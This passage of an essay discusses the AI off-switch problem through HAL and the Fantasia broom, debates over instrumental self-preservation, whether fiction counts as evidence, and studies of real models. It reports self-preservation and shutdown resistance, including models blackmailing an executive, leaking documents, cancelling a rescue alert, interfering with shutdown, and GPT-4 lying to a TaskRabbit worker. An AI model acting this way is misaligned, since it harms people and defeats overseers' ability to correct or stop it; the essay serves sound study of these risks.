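But a broom that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares explains that the corrected objective makes the broom plan as if nobody will ever press it. The broom would let an update delete the button's code as useless, or build helpers that ignore the button. If removing the button freed enough power to raise the chance of a full cauldron from 0.999 to 0.9991, the broom would remove it. A HAL built this way wouldn't kill anyone to avoid disconnection, but it might well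 block the door to its memory room with cargo if that was a convenient place to store it.

Soares wanted an operator to be able to switch the machine between its two goals. He wanted the machine to have a reason to keep the switch working, but no reason to interfere with the operator's choice. At the time of his 2017 talk, he knew of no way to meet all of these requirements at once. Work on the problem has continued, and Nayebi (2026) still starts from the requirements that Soares and colleagues listed.

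### A machine that isn't sure what people want

The broom is certain of its objective, so it can only treat Mickey's attempt to stop it as an obstacle. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) is trying to do what is good for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot moves first, and it can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

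Suppose the robot thinks that its action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20. Being off is worth 0. If the person knows which it is and vetoes the action when it is bad, the robot's choices are worth

act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

switch itself off: 0

propose and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

and the robot leaves its switch alone. By the robot's own standards, being switched off is no longer a loss, because it happens only when the action would have done harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure should wait, since acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9.

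That is a narrow margin, and it depends on the person making no mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice one time in ten, the unsure robot still does well by waiting:

0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6

For the robot that is 99% sure, waiting is now worth only about 8.9, so it acts without asking. It would defer only to a person who was wrong less than about 2% of the time. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different model, where a robot that has no uncertainty will disable its switch if the person is imperfectly rational.

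HAL can't accept that it might be wrong, which makes it almost the opposite of the unsure robot. The off-switch game shows how Kubrick's explanation of the killings fits with the seemingly rival one about protecting the mission, because overconfidence makes protecting the mission from the crew seem worthwhile to HAL.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a person and an AI who each see only part of the situation. In this model, a rational AI always defers to a better-informed person and never to a less-informed one. In Clarke's account, HAL knows the secret purpose of the voyage and Bowman doesn't, which could give even a machine that was working properly, with no guilt or neurosis, a reason to overrule him. Telling the crew more might not help, because according to the paper, simple measures of this kind can backfire.

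The game has other limits. It covers a single decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information about what is good. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, find out for itself, and then decide. Designers also can't just make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be useless.

The robot must also be unsure whether its goal is the right one, not just how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine whose designers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to discover what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates work better than stimulants, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. The designers left only the means of satisfying people open, so their objection to the goal itself can't correct it.

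### Boudry on evolution and conditional goals

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the argument that such a machine would resist seems plausible because we generalise from animals. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026), he traces self-preservation to natural selection, since an animal has to stay alive to pursue anything else. Until recently the only goal-directed agents we knew had evolved, so he thinks we assume that artificial ones will have similar goals, and that we see ourselves in HAL. But he argues that people choose which AI systems to keep, much as breeders do with domestic animals, and favour the friendly and obedient ones. Boudry would expect a survival drive in machines that copied themselves and competed for millions of generations without supervision, and he thinks self-replicating AI should probably be illegal.

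This convincingly explains why audiences believe HAL when it says it is afraid. But it doesn't answer Omohundro, whose chess robot needn't be afraid of anything, or Bostrom, who says a machine may place no value on its survival. Boudry himself says their argument doesn't require emotions. His more serious objection is that a machine's "goal" may be nothing like a person's.

Boudry's example is also about chess. No chess engine resists being unplugged on the verge of checkmate, although it can't win while unplugged. Boudry and Omohundro reach opposite conclusions because they have different machines in mind. A chess engine evaluates only positions on the board and can only move pieces. It has no information about its plug, and its goal ends with the game. Omohundro's robot has information about its plug and can act to keep it from being pulled. Each is right about his own machine. An agent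 that reads a company's email is closer to the robot in this respect, since it may come across a message about its own replacement.

Boudry recommends that designers make every goal conditional and limited in time, so that a machine pursues it "only while you are running" and always subject to new instructions. Whether this removes the reason to resist shutdown depends on how the machine's performance is scored. For example, a robot might deliver one parcel an hour and be able to work for ten hours. If its score is the number of parcels it delivers while running, a shutdown after four hours leaves it with 4 instead of 10, so it still does better by staying on. If its score is its average per hour, it gets 1 either way and has no reason to resist. But if traffic is worse in the afternoon, its average will fall and it would do better to get somebody to switch it off at lunchtime, which is the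 same difficulty Soares had with the button.

A machine that considers only its next step would have no reason to resist being switched off, because it ignores what happens later. For the same reason, it would never charge its battery. That is acceptable for many tasks, since someone else can plug it in, but people want agents largely for work that takes planning.

Boudry also suggests a clause that sets the machine's reward to zero if it resists in any way. In HAL's calculation, resisting would then be worth 0 and accepting shutdown 0.6, so HAL would accept. The clause is a sensible precaution, but it works only if a quiet lie about the antenna counts as resistance. It also deters only a machine that expects a reward above zero from accepting. If HAL were certain that the mission would fail without it, both choices would be worth 0.

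Processes other than natural selection may also be able to make survival an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose owner wants it to shut down. If the agent values the steps towards shutting down in themselves, it may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

### LeCun and Zador on dominance

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, make the related argument that a machine that never went through natural selection has no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people set for it. They mention HAL as an example of the opposite belief, that any sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive, including dominating people. They say we connect intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors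 gain status, but that it doesn't create a wish to dominate any more than horns do. Their counterexample is orangutans, which are clever but live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

Bostrom could accept nearly all of this. He holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, including counting the grains of sand on an island. He argues that a machine's reason to survive comes from its goal, so it would have that reason even if its intelligence came without instincts.

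Russell gave much the same answer when he argued with both men on Facebook, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing that button. Russell stressed that he had given the robot no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

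Zador questioned whether killing people would be the robot's best plan. He argued that attacking real people is risky because they retaliate, and that a robot too powerful to worry about retaliation would have countless other ways to protect itself, such as a forcefield around its off switch. He compared killing people to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the first answer anyone would try. This is a good objection to expecting murder, because the robot in Russell's toy problem has only one way to resist and no penalty for using it. But it gives little reason to doubt that a robot would resist in some way, and Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

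LeCun relied more on good design. He accepted that a goal could in theory give a machine a reason to stay on, but he thought this would matter only if people capable of building a superintelligent machine were stupid enough to give it a goal without safeguards, which would be like building a car without brakes. He also pointed out that a robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. That is true if the robot concludes that it has finished, but a maximiser like Soares's broom is never completely sure that it has.

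If the first safeguards failed, LeCun would add new terms to the machine's objective. But a machine that judges everything by its present objective has a reason to stop people from changing it, because it would then pursue something else. A car's brakes work partly because the engine can't plan around them, as a capable machine might. LeCun's remedy is sound for machines that accept correction, but nobody knew how to guarantee that a capable maximiser would, which is also the trouble with the suspend button.

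As a last resort, LeCun would attack the machine physically or build a second one to defeat it. Bowman does manage to attack HAL physically. In his summary of the debate, Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that building a second machine might leave people worse off, because it would be armed and its designers could get its goal wrong too.

LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell took this as proof that competent people do give powerful systems the wrong objective, and LeCun took it as proof that they notice and correct the mistake. The example supports both claims, but Facebook's engineers could change the objective because their software had no way to oppose the change. It therefore doesn't show what would happen with a system that could resist.

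### What *2001* takes for granted

Kubrick shows that HAL knows about the plan to disconnect it and can resist. He offers much less support for HAL's belief that it is necessary to the mission. Bowman reaches Jupiter with HAL disconnected, so the difference between 0.8 and 0.6 may have existed only in HAL's estimate.

The film contains no argument that the mission should count for more than the crew. HAL says that it does and kills Poole, and the audience has to accept this priority as a fact about HAL. Yet the case for HAL resisting shutdown depends mostly on this assumption. The point about coffee shows only that HAL has some reason to stay on, and a very small concern for human life, or a little doubt about its own judgment, could outweigh that reason. Anyone who wants to argue from HAL to a real machine has to find out what else that machine values and how far it trusts the people who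 can switch it off.

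## When does a fictional case count as evidence?

*2001* shows only that Kubrick and Clarke could imagine a machine that puts its mission ahead of its crew and thought it would make a good film, but viewers can come away feeling that they have seen a machine do this. Yudkowsky described this confusion in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, the first thing he heard was a question about films or Asimov's robots. The usual films were *The Terminator*, in which a defence network called Skynet starts a nuclear war against humanity, and *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules. Nobody who asked thought the films were true, so Yudkowsky had to explain why it was still a mistake to start from them.

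### One story out of many

A novelist has to decide whether something happens and can't just give it a 30% chance, as a forecaster can. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero boards an alien spacecraft with a titanium sword (30% probability), a crowbar (20%) or a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge (45%). Characters can be ignorant, but their author can't say "I don't know", so a story follows a single course of events in full detail.

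Some invented numbers show what this does to a story's chances of coming true. Suppose a film about a computer that seizes a power station depends on ten details, such as who builds the computer, what they connect it to and who ignores the warnings. A viewer finds every detail 80% likely, and the details are independent. The chance that all ten are right is

0.8 × 0.8 × ... × 0.8 (ten times) ≈ 0.11

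or about 11%. The viewer may believe each scene and still ought to bet heavily against the film.

The details of a real story are rarely independent. A company that skips one precaution will probably skip others, which makes the whole story more likely than the 11% we get by treating the details as independent. That figure also applies only to the whole story. If the danger needs just two of the ten details, its chance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and the other eight don't lower it.

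Authors also choose a story's single course of events for its drama. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom asking when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nobody to replace it. Bostrom thinks this may be much more probable than heroes beating back an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. The need for drama also affects how fictional machines behave. Kubrick's HAL would have been more dangerous if it had let the air out while both astronauts were asleep, but that would have ended the film much sooner.

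Yudkowsky next argues that when a question has a great many possible answers, most of the work of finding the right one goes into narrowing them down to a few worth considering. For example, ten yes-or-no details can combine into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different stories. If each good clue rules out half of the remaining stories, it takes eight clues to get down to four, and two more to find the one that will come true. A person who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has picked one of the 1,024 stories without first narrowing them down.

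That opening question also limits what people debate. *The Matrix* brings to mind a war between people and machines, which raises the question of who will win. Yudkowsky says journalists ask him whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot child, though they don't claim that it will be like *2001*. He compares this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. Anyone who accepts the question has already stopped considering other options, including the many kinds of mind that people might build.

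Finally, people cite invented events as if they were history. When Yudkowsky says "Suppose we build a very smart AI", they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened. He caught himself making a similar mistake. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people more intelligent, somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vinge novel who has advanced technology but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was treating fictional events as facts. He decided that he could properly have said only that Vinge *chose* to write Tunç that way, for reasons that may or may not have reflected what Vinge expected to happen.

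### How far a film should move a belief

Even Yudkowsky allows that an author's choice deserves "an appropriate weight of evidence", which may be more than zero. The weight depends on how much more likely the author was to write the story if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced computers will be dangerous, and then learns that a studio has made a film about a killer computer. If such computers really will be dangerous, a studio was 95% likely to make the film. If they won't be, it was 90% likely to make it anyway, because killer computers sell tickets. The two ways in which the film could have come about have these probabilities:

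dangerous, and the film exists: 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095

not dangerous, and the film exists: 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

The new probability of danger is 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.81), or about 10.5%, so the film changes the estimate by half a percentage point.

Ten independent films of this kind would raise it to about 16%. But film-makers watch each other's films, so each film after the first few adds very little evidence.

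A novel could be much stronger evidence if its author consulted engineers and rarely wrote a scene that they called impossible. Suppose this author had a 60% chance of writing about a killer computer if such computers are dangerous, and a 20% chance if they aren't. Her novel should then raise the same reader's belief that they are dangerous from 10% to 25%. But the reader would be relying on the engineers, and would do better to ask them directly.

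In *Learning from Fiction*, Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) use Hilary Mantel's *Bring Up the Bodies* as an example of fiction that is reliable about some things and not others. Readers can reasonably come to believe that the Tudors tried and executed Anne Boleyn for treason, because historical novelists normally respect the major known events. They have less reason to believe that Boleyn was as malign as Mantel's character, since Mantel claims the right to speculate about motives. Mantel may not be trying to inform anyone about the execution, but Currie and colleagues compare the reader to someone who sees a person leave the house with an umbrella and concludes that it is raining. The person isn't trying to tell anyone about the weather, but chose to take the umbrella because of it.

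The reliability of *2001* is similarly uneven. Minsky advised Kubrick without knowing the plot, so the film reflects a little of his opinion about what computers would be able to do and almost none about whether they would kill people.

A story can also be useful if it describes a mechanism that people can check. Currie and colleagues mention *Fail Safe* (1964), a film that purports to show how American bombers could attack the Soviet Union by accident despite the controls then in place. If the film had represented the controls fairly, its viewers would have had a reason to think nuclear war more likely than they had thought. The film is widely accepted to have got the procedures wrong, but somebody who knew the procedures could establish that without having to trust the director.

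### HAL, Skynet and 822 others

Google DeepMind researchers built *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) mainly to test language models and generate rules of conduct for robots, but they also scored the decisions of fictional machines. They asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. The model then listed the important moments in each work from memory, described what the machine did, and generated alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers from 824 works, 95 of which were scientific books. Only 21.2% of the fictional machines' decisions matched what human raters wanted, compared with 52.4% for answers chosen at random.

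The 21.2% is based on six works rather than 824: *2001*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E*, Asimov's "Runaround", Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is nonfiction but contains a famous imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips. Three people rated the answers to 51 questions from these works, and the main results use only the answers on which all the raters agreed. If each question contributes one decision by a fictional machine, 21.2% must be 7 out of 33.

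The figure fairly describes a few celebrated cases, but six other works might have given a very different one. People who get their idea of AI from the celebrated cases still see machines get important decisions wrong about four times in five. That rate is not a sound estimate of how often real machines would fail, just as films about people trapped in lifts are not a sound basis for estimating how often lifts break down.

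The researchers never gave the model the scripts, so the questions depend on what it remembered. They admit that it got Skynet's motive wrong. In the model's version, Skynet attacks to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it sees people as a threat to its own existence. The question about HAL has a similar problem. It describes HAL as responsible "above all" for keeping the mission secret from the crew, and the two astronauts as suspecting that HAL is hiding something. In the film, they suspect HAL of making a mistake, and nobody on screen orders it to put secrecy first. The raters therefore judged HAL on a question that presupposes one of several rival explanations of its behaviour.

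Sermanet and colleagues also used a language model to label the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common reason was misinterpreted orders (14.8%), followed by utilitarian calculation (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%). Self-preservation accounted for only 5.1%. If this is roughly right, fictional machines make bad decisions almost three times as often because they misinterpret orders as because they are trying to save themselves, which isn't the impression HAL and Skynet leave. However, if the model's information about Skynet's motive is wrong, its label for that motive will be wrong too.

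Sermanet and colleagues found that Gemini, Google's language model, chose humane answers to the paperclip question. They infer that an AI that could misunderstand its orders as badly as the one in the story is unlikely to become broadly powerful. This optimistic conclusion also relies on fictional evidence. Gemini was judging a list of answers to a story it already knew, and the researchers themselves say it is unclear whether the results extend to new situations.

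### Insight without evidence

People can still learn from fiction. The cryptographer Wei Dai answered Yudkowsky in a January 2010 post, *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, by distinguishing evidence from insight. A perfect reasoner would have no use for insight because it would already have worked out everything that follows from its knowledge. People haven't done this, so a story can give them a hypothesis that deserves some probability and that they had never considered. Dai compares this to reading a mathematical proof, which saves a great deal of work even if the reader could in theory have found the proof alone.

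Suppose an engineer wants to know why her delivery robot keeps leaving its route. She has considered a faulty map and a practical joke, and gives each a 50% chance. More data can only shift probability between those two. Then she reads a story about a robot that visits charging points because it can't do its job with a flat battery. The story gives her a third explanation, though no evidence that it's true, and she can test it by looking for charging points near the places where her robot left its route. I. J. Good similarly noticed a missing premise in his argument because of the story about a machine that refuses to design its successor.

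Yudkowsky complained that films make people consider possibilities they have no good reason to consider, while Dai's defence is that people also miss possibilities that deserve attention. Both things happen, sometimes to the same reader. One person who replied to Dai had found an amazing new perspective in George Orwell's *1984*, but later decided it had mostly been a source of paranoia. Another said that our ideas about the future should come from serious analysis, and gave *The Terminator* as an example of storytelling and the paperclip machine as an example of analysis. The paperclip machine is as imaginary as Skynet, but Bostrom gave it only the features his argument needs, so a reader can see what the argument assumes.

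The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks that fiction, thought experiments and real experiments all work by exemplification. Fehige and Stuart (2014), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, explain this idea with a paint card. The splotch on the card is a sample of red, and anyone who has seen it can recognise red elsewhere. In the Miller-Urey experiment, chemists made organic compounds from inorganic ones in conditions meant to resemble the early Earth, which gave them a sample of a process that may have happened outside the laboratory. Instead of samples of chemicals, thought experiments and novels can provide samples of abstract patterns, such as a kind of motive or a kind of mistake.

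*2001* is an awkward choice among Elgin's examples, because she thinks an advantage of fiction over life is that we can be certain why a character acted, and Kubrick removed most of the clues to why HAL did. The broom in *Fantasia* is a much better sample. People who have seen it can recognise the same pattern in a program that keeps sending reminders to a customer who has paid. But they can't learn from the broom how many programs behave like it, just as they can't learn from a paint card how many houses are red.

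De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, argue that stories can do some things better than the bare cases philosophers use. In the best-known of these, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. They compare this with an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which the last human survivors are fleeing robots that find them every 33 minutes. Their leaders suspect that a liner with 1,345 passengers is giving away their position, and destroy it. The pursuit stops, and 47,973 people live. As in the trolley case, fewer people die so that more can live, but the audience also sees that the leaders can't be sure about the liner and that the president afterwards keeps its name on a piece of paper on her desk.

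Philosophers leave out such details to keep them from distorting anyone's judgment. De Smedt and De Cruz reply that judgments of the bare cases aren't stable either. In experiments by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, professional philosophers gave different verdicts on trolley cases depending on the order they read them in. Readers of a story also don't have to give a verdict right away. They can follow Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), about a lunar colony without laws or taxes, before deciding what they think of libertarianism.

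This is a good argument that stories help us notice things, but Heinlein's novel also shows the problem with learning more than that from them. As De Smedt and De Cruz point out, real libertarians have to explain what to do about fortunes that began with slavery or looting. The problem hardly arises on Heinlein's Moon, because he had all the colonists or their recent ancestors arrive as convicts and start equal. Readers can learn what such a society might feel like from the inside, but not whether it would last, because Heinlein decides that, just as the writers of *Battlestar Galactica* decided that the pursuit would stop.

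### Norton's argument and Currie's doubts

John Norton, a philosopher of science, holds that a thought experiment gives as much reason to believe its conclusion as the argument it contains, and no more. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, he starts from the premise that thinking alone can't produce new knowledge of the world and can only transform what people already know. A thought experiment does this through an argument presented as a picture or story. Anyone can rewrite it as a list of premises and a conclusion, and many of the particulars will turn out not to matter, such as whether the objects in Galileo's case are stones or bricks.

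Norton's best evidence that vividness isn't enough is that people can construct equally vivid thought experiments with opposite results. One of his examples is about a helicopter. In a simple model, a rotor's lift is the mass of air it moves each second, m, times the speed of that air, v. Doubling the rotor's radius makes the area it sweeps four times as large. If the rotor also turns half as fast, it moves 2m of air at speed v/2, so the lift is

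2m × v/2 = mv

which is what it was before. If somebody repeats this endlessly, they end up with an infinitely large rotor that stands still and still lifts the helicopter. Now start with an ordinary rotor standing still. It gives no lift, and doubling its size doesn't help, so an infinitely large rotor standing still gives no lift either. At least one of these arguments contains a mistake, and staring harder at the imaginary rotor won't reveal it. (The suspicious step is the assumption that whatever stays true through every doubling is also true at infinity.)

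In Clarke's *2001*, HAL kills to avoid disconnection, but in *2010* it cooperates with a plan that will destroy it. Both scenes are believable, so neither can establish what a machine in HAL's position would do. To explain the difference, we have to state what HAL knows and values in each scene, and we can then reason from those assumptions without the story.

Fehige and Stuart report that few philosophers accept Norton's whole account. Tamar Gendler and others think that people doing a thought experiment build a mental model of the situation and draw on practical know-how that they couldn't put into premises. That seems true of stones and ropes, which everyone has handled. This know-how helps much less with HAL, because our practical knowledge of minds comes from people and animals. Someone who imagines being HAL will probably imagine being a person locked in a spaceship, and will feel afraid.

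Gregory Currie doubts that complex stories are good thought experiments. In *Book Symposium*, where he introduces his book on fiction and imagination, he accepts that fiction can sometimes give people reasonable beliefs and skills. But he says that philosophers and literary theorists have made ambitious claims without looking for empirical support, which would have been hard to find. The chapter he wrote with Ferguson and others sets out the objection to treating novels as thought experiments. A thought experiment works best when it is short and describes one problem precisely, without subplots or rhetoric. Admired novels are long and crowded, and are written to arouse feelings that may have nothing to do with whether a claim is true. A novelist can also make an opinion attractive by giving it to an attractive character.

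Borstner and Todorović, in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, also reject Elgin's claim that fictions are thought experiments. Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, defends fiction against Currie, arguing that Currie undervalues imagination and misunderstands science, which aims at bold discoveries that often overturn what seemed secure. But a bold scientific idea becomes a discovery when somebody tests it. The Miller-Urey experiment was a test because it might have produced no organic compounds. *2001* doesn't test an idea in this way, because its makers decided that HAL would refuse to open the doors.

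For stories about AI, Norton's rule is the more useful one, even if he is wrong about some thought experiments in physics. It requires only a restatement. Dai's insights are compatible with it because they are suggestions about which premises to consider, and those premises still need independent support.

### *Fantasia* and *The Terminator*

Soares seems to break the rule against fictional evidence when he dismisses the Terminator and then uses the broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. Neither film was meant as a forecast. The flood in *Fantasia* comes from a poem by Goethe, who presumably wanted a crisis for his story. The two films are about equally weak as evidence about real machines, worth roughly half a percentage point each.

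Soares is consistent as long as the broom in *Fantasia* only illustrates his calculation. Without Mickey and the broom, it is still true that a machine that maximizes only the probability of a full cauldron will choose 0.9999 over 0.999. But if we replace Skynet in *The Terminator* with "a machine that controls missiles and expects a lower score if people switch it off", we also get an argument, the one Omohundro made about a chess robot. So Soares can't justify preferring *Fantasia* by saying that it alone contains an argument.

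He has a better reason in Yudkowsky's point about setting the terms of the debate. People who start from *The Terminator* tend to assume hatred, metal skeletons and a war that humans might win, none of which the argument needs. The broom story adds fewer unnecessary details, but it still has some, since the broom is too simple to understand what Mickey wants and the sorcerer can put everything right when he gets home. Someone who starts from the broom may conclude that a machine with more common sense would be safe, which is what Barnett and MIRI disagree about.

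Soares goes further when he calls the broom "pretty realistic". That is a claim about how real AI systems behave, so the evidence for it would have to come from those systems.

### Stories written as forecasts

Scenario fiction is a harder case because its writers do mean to say something about the real future. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, roughly month by month as its AI systems take over AI research. The story has two endings. In one, the race with China continues and the AI systems eventually kill everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in charge.

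*AI 2027* states that it aims for accuracy. Its writers also thought that writing out one concrete course of events had made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. Dai makes the same argument about readers. They published separate forecasts with ranges of dates, and some of them expected events to take longer than they do in the story. The forecasts express uncertainty that the story leaves out, so a reader who remembers only the title will remember a single year.

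One prominent critic, a physicist who blogs as titotal, mostly ignored the plot of *AI 2027* and examined the forecasting model behind it. He objected that one version of the model assumed a curve that reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts, so the data had little influence on the answer. By Norton's standard this is the right kind of criticism, because it attacks a premise and no improvement to the story could answer it. Multiplying together the chances of every event in the story to get a tiny number would be a weaker criticism. The exact story was always very unlikely, but the claim that AI systems could speed up AI research requires only a few of its events.

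Yudkowsky himself turned to scenario fiction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, eighteen years after his essay. He and Soares tell of an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that made it and causes human extinction. They say the ending is easier to predict than the events leading to it, and they don't offer the story as a forecast of those events. In the same way, we can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves.

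This is consistent with the essay if readers give Sable no weight and judge the book by the argument in its other chapters. But according to the essay, a vivid story influences even people who know it is invented, so a reader who has just read about Sable winning may find the argument more convincing. The comparison with chess doesn't make the ending a safe prediction. We expect the chess program to win because we have seen thousands of chess games, but nobody has seen a game like the one Sable plays. The prediction therefore has to depend on the argument that AI systems will end up with aims very different from ours.

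Alexander, reviewing the book, found the story needlessly dramatic and disliked its reliance on a sudden jump in the machine's abilities. A reader who shares his doubt should think Sable's story less likely, but should find the argument weaker only if it also depends on the jump. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain more generally, in their reply *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that such stories can't be proved wrong. *AI 2027* is less open to this complaint because it dates its events, so readers can check whether they happen, though the same detail makes the scenario less likely to come true.

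### A test for appeals to fiction

Anyone who meets a fictional machine in an argument can ask four questions:

1. What is the claim, without the story?
2. What supports each premise apart from the story?
3. What would have to change for the opposite ending to be equally believable?
4. How likely was the author to write this if the claim is false?

Take the assertion "HAL shows that a computer will kill people to avoid being switched off." Without the story, the claim is that a machine with an important task will kill anyone who is about to stop it. (This already assumes that HAL was protecting its mission, which is only one explanation of what it did.)

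The claim that a machine like HAL would kill people to avoid being switched off needs three premises. The first is that the machine would do better at its task by staying on, which Omohundro and Bostrom argue without relying on HAL. The second is that it would be able to kill, which engineers can check by looking at what it is connected to. The third is that it would value the task more than people's lives, and the film's only evidence for this is HAL's behaviour.

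The opposite ending is believable in Clarke's sequel, where HAL cooperates once its task is to save the crew. The killings in *2001* therefore depend on what HAL values, and that premise has no support outside the story.

Kubrick needed something to go wrong on the long, quiet voyage in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a murderous computer would have served him equally well even if real computers were never going to hurt anybody. A viewer who thought there was a 10% chance of machines like HAL before seeing the film should therefore raise that estimate only to about 10.5%.

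## Do present AI systems act like these fictional machines, and did they learn it from fiction?

HAL is poor evidence about what a real machine would do when someone is about to stop it, but researchers can put a real machine in a similar position and see what it does. The best-known attempt is the agentic misalignment study that Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025, which Alimardani compares to HAL.

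### The blackmail study

Each model handled a company's email, from which it learned that it was going to be replaced and that Kyle, the executive responsible, was having an affair. Lynch and colleagues had also told the model that its main goal was to serve American interests, but the emails showed that the company's new leaders had other priorities. The model therefore faced a conflict of goals as well as a threat of replacement.

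The 16 models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of their trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Many models wrote out their reasons first. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, quotes a typical case. The model writes that its goal is to serve American interests, that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability", and that it should therefore use what it knows about the affair. This is the same reasoning as in Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, except that the goal is to serve American interests rather than to play chess.

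The researchers also varied the situation and found that the harmful behavior depended on it and wasn't a random fault. Some models still resorted to blackmail when their replacement would have pursued the same goal, which left only the threat of being replaced. In another version, a model could leak secret documents to a competitor. Some models did so when the company's plans conflicted with their goal, even though nobody meant to replace them. No model leaked anything when there was neither a conflict nor a threat.

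In the version closest to *2001*, which was also the most contrived, Kyle is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models tested canceled it in at least some trials. In separate tests with invented tasks, Palisade Research found that some models interfered with their own shutdown.

### Tests that somebody wrote

Kyle is no more real than Dave Bowman, and the researchers arranged the plot so that blackmail was the obvious next step.

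The study's percentages alone can't forecast how often blackmail would happen in real use, because the study couldn't measure how often companies create the conditions it tested. Suppose one company in 100,000 gives an agent a strong goal, lets it read about its own replacement, and leaves the manager's secret where it can find it. A model that resorts to blackmail in 96% of such cases would do so at about one company in 104,000. When Anthropic announced the results, it said it knew of no such case in real use.

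The announcement also said that the harmful behaviours came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning" (quoted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Someone could agree that the email the model sent was "blackmail" without accepting this explanation, which describes a mind behind the email.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on AI "scheming", which means secretly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, by comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The paper argues that the ape researchers too readily attributed human traits to animals, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. In one famous anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may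 have invented a name for swans, or she may have seen some water and then a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed the recordings and concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers.

Popular accounts of a GPT-4 test exaggerate how much the model did by itself. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker jokingly asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model answered that it wasn't a robot and had a vision impairment. In retellings such as Yuval Noah Harari's in *Nexus* (2024), GPT-4 goes to the site, finds a human and tricks him, as if it had worked out the whole scheme itself. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell read the evaluators' fuller notes and found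 that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit. A person also operated the website, since the model couldn't, though the model did come up with the lie itself.

The blackmail study is much stronger evidence than an anecdote, because it ran many trials on many models and compared conditions. The criticism of its language seems right, though. HAL makes the problem worse, because readers who remember his fear of being disconnected will easily assume that the models feel it too.

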